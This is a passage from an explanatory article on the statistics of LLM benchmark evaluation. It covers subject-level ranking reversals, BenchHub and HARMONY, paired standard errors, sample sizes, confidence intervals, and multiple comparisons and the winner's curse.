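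The reversal in medicine is better supported. GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.4 overall but trails it by 3.2 points in medicine, where the standard error is at most 1.3 points, so it is probably worse on these 57 questions. But 3.2 points is equivalent to fewer than two questions, so other medical questions might give a different result. GPT-5.5's 24-point gain in law is too large to come from random variation in the answers, but it could come from just two of the six law questions, so it might not hold on other law questions either.

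The order of the three models changes more between whole benchmarks than between subjects. Xu and Wu also used 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and the 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

| Benchmark | Items | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 500 | 63.4% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| Omni-MATH hard | 100 | 45.7% | 53.0% | 48.9% |
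| IFBench, strict marking | 300 | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| IFBench, loose marking | 300 | 69.1% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

Sol comes first on the knowledge test, second in mathematics and last in following instructions. The instruction-following result depends on how strictly the evaluators mark the format. IFBench's loose marking applies a fixed set of small formatting changes to an answer before checking it, which removes almost all of Sol's deficit to GPT-5.5. A company whose software needs exactly formatted answers would still see the deficit.

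### Gains and losses that cancel out

A small change in an overall score can also hide large changes on individual questions. Xu and Wu took each upgrade a customer might make, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, or directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol. For every item they compared how often the two models were right in 50 attempts. They counted an item as reliably changed if it met two conditions:

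- A Fisher exact test, which compares two sets of right and wrong counts, found a significant difference. Xu and Wu adjusted the threshold so that false alarms should make up only about 5% of the significant results.
- The share of correct answers rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points.

In all nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark, some items reliably improved and others reliably got worse.

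| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score, points | Items improved | Items worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
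| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on 38 SuperGPQA questions and worse on 22, but its total score was higher by the equivalent of only about seven questions. A customer who needed answers to those 22 questions would have been better off with GPT-5.5, the older model.

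Random variation in the answers cannot explain these changes. To check, Xu and Wu pooled the two models' 100 answers to each item, assigned 50 at random to each model and repeated the analysis. They did this 1,000 times for each combination. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no item counted as changed.

Most evaluations use far fewer than 50 answers per item, so they would miss many of these changes. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per item from each model, 232 of the 457 reliable changes did not show up, and 18 appeared to go in the wrong direction.

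The shares of changed items are probably higher than on most benchmarks, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many items that the models got right in some attempts and wrong in others. Items that every model always gets right or always gets wrong cannot show any change. In a trial with 30 items per benchmark, 70% of the Omni-MATH items had mixed results, compared with 27% for GPQA Diamond and 7% for MMLU-Pro.

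Losses can also be concentrated in one subject. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two upgrades of small open models on 500 MMLU-Pro questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics, asking each question ten times. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6 points higher overall than Llama 3 8B, but in physics it did better on only 66 questions for every 100 on which it did worse. Qwen3 8B scored 2.8 points higher overall than Qwen 2.5 7B, but in law it did better on only 80 questions for every 100 on which it did worse. The Qwen result is less firm than the Llama result because the newer Qwen model did worse on 254 questions, and shuffling the version labels could produce as many as 299.

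### BenchHub and 15 open-weight models

Comparing a few pairs of models is not enough to show how often rankings generally change between subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 existing benchmarks in ten languages. A small language model labels each question with its subject, the skill it requires and whether it depends on a particular culture. The six broad subjects (science, technology, humanities and social science, art and sports, culture, and social intelligence) divide into 64 narrower categories.

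BenchHub tested 15 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 32,954 English questions. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Olmo families and had from about 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. BenchHub used at most 150 questions per category for each question format to keep large categories from dominating.

Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and 31 of these (29.5%) changed order between the science ranking and the art and sports ranking. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would change order. The rankings therefore agree more than they disagree, but using science results alone to rank models on art and sports would put about three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

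For each model, the team also compared its best and worst ranks across the subjects. The median gap was 5 places out of a possible 14, compared with 3 across skills and 2 across the culture labels. These gaps are not directly comparable because there are six subjects, three skills and only two culture labels, and a model with more ranks has more chances to get an unusually high or low one.

Models with similar overall scores can still have quite different subject profiles. The team took all pairs whose overall accuracies were within five points of each other and calculated a profile gap for each pair. With $K$ subjects, this is the average size of the subject differences, ignoring which model is ahead:

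$$\text{profile gap}=\frac{|a_1-b_1|+|a_2-b_2|+\dots+|a_K-b_K|}{K}$$

The median overall gap between these pairs was 1.24 points, but the median profile gap by subject was 4.70 points, and the largest was 8.46. Two models with similar overall scores therefore typically differ by almost five points in a given subject. The median profile gap was 5.02 points by skill and 4.49 by culture label.

Some of that difference could be noise, because chance errors widen a profile gap even when two models are equally good. This effect is larger when a subject has fewer questions. The six broad subjects average about 5,500 questions each, so chance alone would produce a gap of less than one point. In a narrow category with 150 questions, two equally good models with 60% accuracy could differ by about 4.5 points on average. The differences in the broad subjects are therefore probably real, but a similar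 gap in a narrow category could easily be due to chance.

The 31 reversals are harder to judge. A reversal counts the same whether the models are 0.1 or ten points apart, and *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* does not report how many are statistically significant. Even a significant reversal may have causes other than subject knowledge. The art and science questions come partly from different benchmarks, with different formats and levels of difficulty, and a model may handle one format better. Also, about 13% of the subject labels are wrong.

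### Changing the mix of questions

The BenchHub team also measured how much the mix of subjects affects scores and ranks. They compared four ways of choosing 1,000 questions:

- at random from the whole set
- in fixed proportions from each subject
- in the proportions of MixEval, a benchmark designed to match real users' questions
- in the proportions of Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena

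The last two have quite different contents. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MixEval but only 25.5% of Chatbot Arena.

The team drew 100 sets of English questions with each of the four methods. On average, a model's accuracy varied by 3.39 points between methods, and the largest change was 4.95 points. With 100 sets per method, chance should mostly average out of these differences. The choice of mix can therefore change a score by more than twice the standard error, which is 1.5 points for an accuracy near 60% on 1,000 questions.

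Score changes affect the ranking only if some models gain more than others. The team compared each model's ranks between every pair of methods, making 90 comparisons across the 15 models. The ranks differed significantly in 48 of them (53.3%). With 100 sets per method, a test can detect a very small shift, such as a model coming sixth slightly more often than seventh, so this result does not mean that half the ranking was wrong. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* notes that the leaderboard as a whole can keep its structure while individual models change places.

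The team also built a test for an imaginary legal chatbot from English questions that required legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. They compared its top five models with the top five on a general test that drew evenly on all subjects.

| Rank | Legal chatbot test | General test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
| 2 | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| 3 | Olmo 3.1 32B | Qwen3-32B |
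| 4 | Gemma 3 12B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
| 5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B |

The smaller Qwen model overtakes the larger one, Gemma 3 12B enters the top five, and Qwen3-32B drops out. In a similar test for a Korean guide to traditional arts, the first two places stay the same but the models below them change. The top five changes in all five of the uses tested.

The comparison gives only ranks, not scores, so a few questions could account for the swap at the top of the legal test. The legal test also requires free-form answers and more reasoning than the general one, so a model could rank higher on it without being any better at law. The result is therefore weak evidence about legal knowledge, though all these differences between the tests may matter to someone building a legal chatbot.

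### HARMONY, a measure of uneven performance

Comparing models subject by subject takes a lot of work, and many benchmarks have no subject labels. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes HARMONY, a single number from 0 to 1 that measures how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. The higher it is, the more fairly the overall score summarizes most of the benchmark rather than only some parts.

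The calculation starts by dividing the questions into groups, which is called a partition. To form the groups, Uzunoğlu and colleagues record the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next pieces of text as it goes through the correct answer to each question. A clustering program then groups questions with similar probabilities. It tries every number of groups from 2 to 20 and keeps the one that separates the questions most cleanly. Evaluators can also use existing subjects as the groups.

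The next step measures how close each group's accuracy is to the overall accuracy. If group $s$ has accuracy $a_s$ and a share $w_s$ of the questions, the overall accuracy $\mu$ is the sum of all the products $w_sa_s$. The closeness of the group is

$$q_s=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_s-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right)$$

This function, a Gaussian kernel, equals 1 when the group's accuracy matches the overall accuracy and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $b$ sets how quickly it falls. Uzunoğlu and colleagues set $b$ to 1.4826 times the median distance of the group accuracies from their own median, or to 0.02, whichever is larger.

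Each group then gets a share $p_s$, which is larger for groups that have many questions and are close to the overall accuracy:

$$p_s=\frac{w_sq_s}{w_1q_1+w_2q_2+\dots+w_Kq_K}$$

HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread, divided by its largest possible value for $K$ groups:

$$H=-\frac{p_1\ln p_1+p_2\ln p_2+\dots+p_K\ln p_K}{\ln K}$$

It is 1 if all groups have equal shares and close to 0 if one group has nearly everything.

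Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. For each benchmark, they calculated the average HARMONY across models and its variance between models. Benchmarks with a high average tended to have a low variance, with a correlation of −0.79, so when a benchmark's overall score was representative on average, it was usually representative for most of the models. The pattern was weaker among MMLU's subjects, with a correlation of −0.40.

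The researchers then removed questions that were very similar to others, to see whether the overall scores would hold. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ, but often changed significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as the medical test PubMedQA. However, they deliberately removed more questions from the low-HARMONY benchmarks, which can by itself cause a larger change.

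Models A and B from the earlier example illustrate a limitation of HARMONY, with law, biology and physics as the groups. Model A's subject accuracies span 30 points and Model B's span 6. B is more even, so it should have the higher value if HARMONY measures the size of the gaps.

| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Median subject accuracy | 80% | 82% |
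| Median distance from that median | 10 points | 2 points |
| Bandwidth | 14.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Closeness of law, biology and physics | 0.85, 0.93, 0.07 | 0.85, 0.93, 0.07 |
| Shares of law, biology and physics | 0.64, 0.35, 0.01 | 0.64, 0.35, 0.01 |
| HARMONY | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Both models score 0.63. In every subject, A's accuracy is exactly five times as far from its overall accuracy as B's is from its own. A's bandwidth is also five times as large, so the two differences cancel. Any two profiles of the same shape would also get equal scores, unless the spread is so small that the minimum bandwidth of two points applies.

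Uzunoğlu and colleagues intended HARMONY to describe how performance is distributed, and they contrast it with measures such as variance, which capture the size of the differences. But a reader who sees 0.63 for both models could easily conclude that they are equally uneven. Publishing the range of subject accuracies next to HARMONY would prevent this.

The number of questions in each subject also affects HARMONY. If a third model scored 80% in all three subjects, its HARMONY would be 0.82, because law has six times as many questions as physics. If the three subjects had equal numbers of questions, the third model's HARMONY would be 1, and A and B would both rise to 0.89 with the same subject accuracies. A low value can therefore mean that the model's accuracy varies between subjects, that the benchmark has more questions in some subjects than in others, or both.

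HARMONY also measures one model at a time, so it cannot show whether two models change order between subjects. The same model could lead in every subject even if both have low values, for example because both are weak in physics. Models with high values can still change order if their scores are close.

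## How few questions per subject make the scores uncertain

The median MMLU subject has 173 questions. That is usually enough to detect a gap of ten points between two models, but not a gap of two or three.

### The standard error of one accuracy

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of answering a randomly chosen item in a subject correctly. The item scores 1 or 0, so its variance is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

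The total over $n$ independent items has $n$ times this variance. Dividing the total by $n$ to get an accuracy divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error is the square root, with the observed accuracy $a$ in place of the unknown $p$:

$$SE(a)=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

In the example with law, biology and physics, Model A scored 90% on 600 law items and 60% on 100 physics items. Its standard error is 1.2 points in law and 4.9 in physics. The standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

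### The difference between two models

If two models answer separate random sets of items, their chance errors are independent and the variances add:

$$SE(a-b)=\sqrt{SE(a)^2+SE(b)^2}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. The table uses this unpaired formula for Models A and B.

| Subject | Items | A's lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
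|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 600 | +6 | 1.9 | +2.2 to +9.8 (±3.8) |
| Biology | 300 | −2 | 3.2 | −8.3 to +4.3 (±6.3) |
| Physics | 100 | −18 | 6.4 | −30.6 to −5.4 (±12.6) |
| Overall, question-weighted | 1,000 | +1.2 | 1.6 | −2.0 to +4.4 (±3.2) |

The law and physics intervals exclude zero, so the data support a real lead for A in law and for B in physics, though testing many subjects together calls for a stricter threshold. The biology and overall intervals include zero. The benchmark therefore gives stronger evidence about which model is better at law or physics than about which is better overall.

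The overall margin of 3.2 points applies if a repeat of the test would have the same number of items in each subject. If those numbers could vary, the margin would be 3.3 points.

B's lead on the subject-weighted average is also uncertain, at 4.7 points plus or minus 4.9. Physics has only 100 items but gets a third of the weight in that average, so its large error carries over into the overall score. Equal subject weights therefore tend to make an overall score noisier when some subjects are small.

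Checking whether two models' error bars overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test of whether their scores differ. In physics, the two models' margins of error are 9.6 and 8.1 points, so their bars overlap whenever the gap between the scores is less than 17.7 points. The margin on the difference is only 12.6 points, so a gap of 15 points would be significant even though the bars overlap.

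### Why pairing helps

Models A and B answered the same items, and the unpaired formula ignores this. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models on each item: +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Let $r$ be the disagreement rate, the share of items that only one of the models gets right, and let $\delta$ be the gap in accuracy. The squared difference is 1 on every item where the models disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its average is $r$. As Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, show, the variance per item is then $r-\delta^2$, and the standard error of the gap is

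$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{r-\delta^2}{n}}$$

The disagreement rate $r$ counts only the items that one model gets right and the other misses. If the models' answers in law were unrelated, they would disagree on about 23% of the items. Real models tend to miss the same items, which lowers $r$ and narrows the interval. Suppose A and B disagree on 60 of the 600 law items, with A alone right on 48 and B alone right on 12. The margin of error on A's six-point lead is then 2.5 points, compared with 3.8 if their answers were unrelated.

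In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The paired formula needed fewer items for every pair, by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39).

Pairing would not settle the two uncertain results in the example. In biology, B's lead would be significant only if the models disagreed on eight or fewer of the 300 questions. A's overall lead of 1.2 points would not be significant under any pattern of answers. The subject gaps imply at least 60 disagreements (36 in law, 6 in biology and 18 in physics), and even with exactly 60, the margin of error would be 1.4 points.

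A paired comparison requires each model's result on every item. Readers with only the published accuracies have to use the unpaired formula, which usually gives a wider interval than necessary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers who compare models publish the paired differences with their standard errors, along with the correlation between the models' scores.

### How many items a three-point gap requires

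Before running a test, evaluators can calculate how large a gap it could reliably detect. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that a real gap of that size would be statistically significant in 80% of repetitions. A true gap of 1.96 standard errors would be significant only about half the time, because the observed gap falls below the true one as often as above it. Reaching 80% power requires a true gap 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.

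Setting the gap $\delta$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives the number of items. For two models with accuracy near $p$, tested on separate items, each model needs

$$n=\frac{2.80^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

At 80% accuracy, detecting a three-point gap between two models requires about 2,800 items per model. For a paired test, in which both models answer the same items, $r-\delta^2$ replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the sample-size formula, where $p$ is accuracy, $\delta$ is the accuracy gap, and $r$ is the share of items on which the models disagree. The paired test requires about 1,700 shared items if the models disagree on 20% of them, and about 860 if they disagree on 10%.

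Miller's own example, also for a three-point gap, requires 969 questions. Miller uses a variance of 1/9 for the paired difference, derived from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. But that correlation gives a variance of 1/12, which would require about 730 questions. A variance of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

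That advice concerns a whole benchmark, and very few subjects are that large. Zhuang and colleagues turn the paired formula around to give the smallest gap that a test of $n$ items can detect with 80% power. They leave out the small $\delta^2$ term, which makes the result slightly cautious:

$$\delta_{\min}\approx 2.80\sqrt{\frac{r}{n}}$$

The table applies this to the benchmarks described earlier, assuming 20% disagreement. It also gives the 95% margin for a single model with 80% accuracy.

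| Subject | Items | Margin for one model, points | Smallest detectable gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 14,042 | ±0.7 | 1.1 |
| MMLU, professional law | 1,534 | ±2.0 | 3.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | about 1,025 | ±2.4 | 3.9 |
| MMLU, median subject | 173 | ±6.0 | 9.5 |
| MMLU, college physics | 102 | ±7.8 | 12.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, engineering | about 100 | ±7.8 | 12.5 |
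| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 93 | ±8.1 | 13.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 86 | ±8.5 | 13.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 19 | ±18.0 | 28.7 |

No subject in these three benchmarks has the 1,700 questions needed to detect a three-point gap at this level of disagreement. Giving each of MMLU's 57 subjects that many would take about 97,000 questions, seven times as many as the actual test has. GPQA Diamond's 19 biology questions are enough to distinguish only models whose accuracy differs greatly.

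In subjects with few questions, the differences that do reach significance are also exaggerated. If a subject has 102 questions and two models disagree on 20% of them, the observed gap between their scores has to exceed about 8.5 points to be significant. If the true gap is three points, any significant gap in the right direction is at least 2.8 times the true one.

Even a large benchmark may be unable to separate adjacent models in the ranking. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items, and called a pair resolved if its observed gap was at least 2.80 paired standard errors. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs did not meet this standard, which is stricter than ordinary significance. On the HellaSwag benchmark, for example, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 items, which is just significant at the usual 0.05 level ($p=0.049$). Detecting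 a gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many items.

Common statistical software can also lead evaluators to plan a paired test that is too small. In Kotawala's example, comparing two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their answers requires 1,028 shared items. Two widely used tools, G\*Power and R's pwr package, return 736 items per model for an unpaired test. A user who then multiplies by one minus the correlation, a textbook adjustment for paired data, gets 515, about half the correct number. The adjustment leaves out the second model's variance.

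### Intervals for small subjects

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. The approximation is poor with few questions, and it is worst when the score is near 0% or 100%, where the true distribution is lopsided and the estimated standard error shrinks towards zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulations to test how often different types of interval contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). With 100 items, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower for smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also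 contained it less often than their stated rate.

They recommend the Wilson interval for a single accuracy. The normal interval estimates the standard error from the observed accuracy. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true accuracy $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, of the observed accuracy $a$. Solving for $p$, with $z=1.96$, gives

$$\frac{a+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{\dfrac{z}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4na(1-a)+z^2}$$

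Suppose a model answers 18 of GPQA Diamond's 19 biology questions correctly, an accuracy of 94.7%. The normal interval is 94.7% plus or minus 10.0 points, or 84.7% to an impossible 104.8%. The Wilson interval is centred at $(0.947+0.101)/1.202=87.2\%$ with a half-width of 11.9 points, so it runs from 75.4% to 99.1%. If the model got all 19 right, the normal interval would have no width, as if the model could never miss a biology question, while the Wilson interval would run from 83.2% to 100%.

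Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $S$ correct answers out of $n$, the accuracy has a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$. For 18 out of 19, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 75.1% to 98.8%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. The starting assumption affects the result, but it makes little difference with a few hundred items.

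In newer simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested intervals for sets of 15 to 100 items. It also recommends the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score. For the difference between two models, a method from the statisticians Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian interval. The Bonett and Price method adds one imaginary item that only the first model gets right and one that only the second gets right, then applies the paired formula to the enlarged set. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for sets of fewer than 15 items, and GPQA Diamond's biology section is only just above that limit.

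DeepSeek-R1 probably answered nine of the 62 engineering questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly, and o3-mini four. The published scores do not include how many questions both models got right. The best case for DeepSeek-R1 is that it got all four of o3-mini's questions right and five more. With the two imaginary items that the Bonett-Price method adds, that is six wins to one out of 64, and the interval for DeepSeek-R1's lead runs from −0.1 to +15.7 points. The McNemar mid-p test, which Arawjo recommends for the same kind of data, gives a $p$-value of 0.03. Even the best case is therefore borderline, because the interval just includes zero while the $p$-value is just under 0.05. If o3-mini got even one question right that DeepSeek-R1 missed, the $p$-value would rise to 0.07.

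### Items that come in groups

All these formulas treat items as independent draws, but some benchmarks ask several questions about the same text or repeat a question in several languages. A model that misunderstands the text may then miss all its questions. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors. If $s_{ic}$ is the score on item $i$ of group $c$ and $\bar s$ is the overall accuracy, the clustered standard error is

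$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each group, then squares each group's sum. If a group's items tend to be answered right or wrong together, their deviations tend to have the same sign, so the sum is larger and the standard error grows. If the items are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

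Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.1 on the reading test RACE-H. The number of questions per group does not determine the size of the correction, so it has to be calculated from the data.

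Evaluators can also treat each subject as a group. When Kotawala did this with MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, the number of unresolved pairs among the top ten models rose from four to six. Grouping by subject tests whether a lead would hold in a new selection of subjects, rather than on new questions in the same subjects. In the running example, the margin of error on A's overall lead grows from 3.2 points to about 7, because A's results against B range from +6 to −18 across subjects. The example has only three subjects, which is far too few for a reliable margin, and even MMLU-Pro's 14 are not many.

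The wider interval is appropriate for a claim about general ability, which extends beyond the subjects in the test. A law firm that cares only about law doesn't need the wider interval, but it should still group law questions that share a text.

### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Miller therefore splits the score on an item into the model's long-run average on that item, $x$, and a random deviation from it. Let $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ be the variance of these averages between questions, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance between runs on the same question. With $K$ runs per question, the variance of the overall accuracy is

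$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

More runs shrink only the second term. The first comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

In Miller's example, the questions' long-run average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\sigma^2$ is 1/6. Running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but even unlimited runs could cut it by only two thirds. In a subject with 19 such questions, the standard error would fall from 11.5 points with one run to 8.1 with four, and more runs could not bring it below 6.6. An evaluator who mistook the 76 answers from four runs for answers to 76 separate questions would report a standard error of 5.7 points instead of 8.1.

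The same limit applies to comparisons between models. In another example, Miller takes a benchmark of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, and again sets the variance of the difference between the models' long-run averages at 1/9. Going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, but no number of further runs would bring it below about 6.6.

When a model answers with a single letter, evaluators can remove the second term without repeated runs by scoring each question with the probability the model assigns to the correct letter. A model that puts 70% on the right answer scores 0.7 on that question. This does not work if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability then depends on what it wrote.

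Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, does not necessarily make scores more certain. At a temperature of zero, a model gives its most probable answer every time. On a true-or-false question, a model that was right 60% of the time is then always right, and one that was right 40% of the time is always wrong. In Miller's example, this triples $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ from 1/12 to 1/4, so all the variance that repeated runs could have reduced becomes variance they cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change the model's average accuracy. Miller advises evaluators not to change the temperature unless they want to study the model at the new setting.

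### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether the choice of questions should count as error depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), publication AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions from which the benchmark is treated as a sample.

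Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but very different margins of error. If Model A always gave the same answers, its benchmark accuracy on the 100 physics items would be exactly 60%, with no error. Its generalized accuracy would still have a standard error of 4.9 points, because it might score higher or lower on another 100 physics items. Likewise, the finding that GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in medicine is about their benchmark accuracy on 57 questions.

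NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, uses GPQA Diamond to show that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ordinary standard error includes uncertainty from the choice of questions, so it is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

Most claims about subjects concern generalized accuracy, since few people are interested in only the 19 biology questions in GPQA Diamond. But the wider population of questions is partly hypothetical, because GPQA Diamond's questions were not drawn at random from all science questions. Its confidence intervals therefore apply, at best, to other questions that would have passed the same checks by experts and non-experts. They do not account for how real scientific work may differ from such questions.

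### NIST's mixed model

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, the probability that language model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(C_m-D_i)$$

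where $C_m$ is the ability, $D_i$ is the difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difficulties are treated as draws from a normal distribution, which stands for the wider population of questions. A language model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Averaging these chances over the whole distribution of difficulties gives its generalized accuracy.

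Keller and colleagues applied their approach to 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a small multilingual version of MMLU). On GPQA Diamond, the mixed model gave similar accuracies to simple averaging but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty and ability combine, some of which evaluators can check against the data. The method is also less suited to very small tests, as Arawjo warns that mixed models are hard to fit to small samples.

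GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions had higher estimated difficulty for the 22 models than its physics or biology questions. The question writers' own difficulty labels, such as "hard undergraduate" and "expert", had little relation to these estimates. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

Chemistry was also a weak subject for the reasoning models of early 2025. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* reports that their accuracy in physics was more than 25% higher than in chemistry or biology, perhaps because many of the physics problems break down into simple mathematical steps. The two studies agree about chemistry, but only the older one finds biology similarly hard. The models may have improved at biology since then, but 19 questions are too few to establish how hard biology is in general.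 Testing more models would not help, because they would all answer the same 19 questions.

The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the error more on the logic task, while extra questions would help more on the table task.

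## Comparing many models on many subjects at once

A paired comparison tests whether two models differ in one subject. A leaderboard with 15 models and 57 subjects allows thousands of such tests, and some will show a difference where none exists.

### False differences in a long subject table

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models. If two models are equal in all 57 MMLU subjects, a reader who tests every subject will find 57 × 0.05 = 2.85 false differences on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

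$$1-0.95^{57}\approx 95\%$$

On average, half of these false differences favour each model, so a developer has about a 76% chance of finding at least one subject in which its model significantly beats an equally good rival.

Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so comparing every pair on each of 57 subjects takes 105 × 57 = 5,985 tests. If all the models were equal, about 299 of these tests would be significant at the 5% level on average. Dependence between the tests doesn't change that average, but it does change the chance of at least one false difference. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equal models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. The chance of at least one false difference was 19%, compared with 26% for six independent tests, because pairs that share a model tend to give false differences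 together. Independence is a better approximation when one pair of models is compared across 57 subjects, because each subject has different questions.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose 15 models all have a true accuracy of 80% in a subject with 100 items. Each observed score has a standard error of 4 points, and the model that comes first is the one with the luckiest error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overstatement as

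$$\sigma\, m_N$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 15 models $m_N$ is 1.74, so the best one will appear about 7 points above its true level. The worst will appear about 7 points below, and the subject table will show a spread of 14 points between equal models. Statisticians call the overstatement of the top score the winner's curse.

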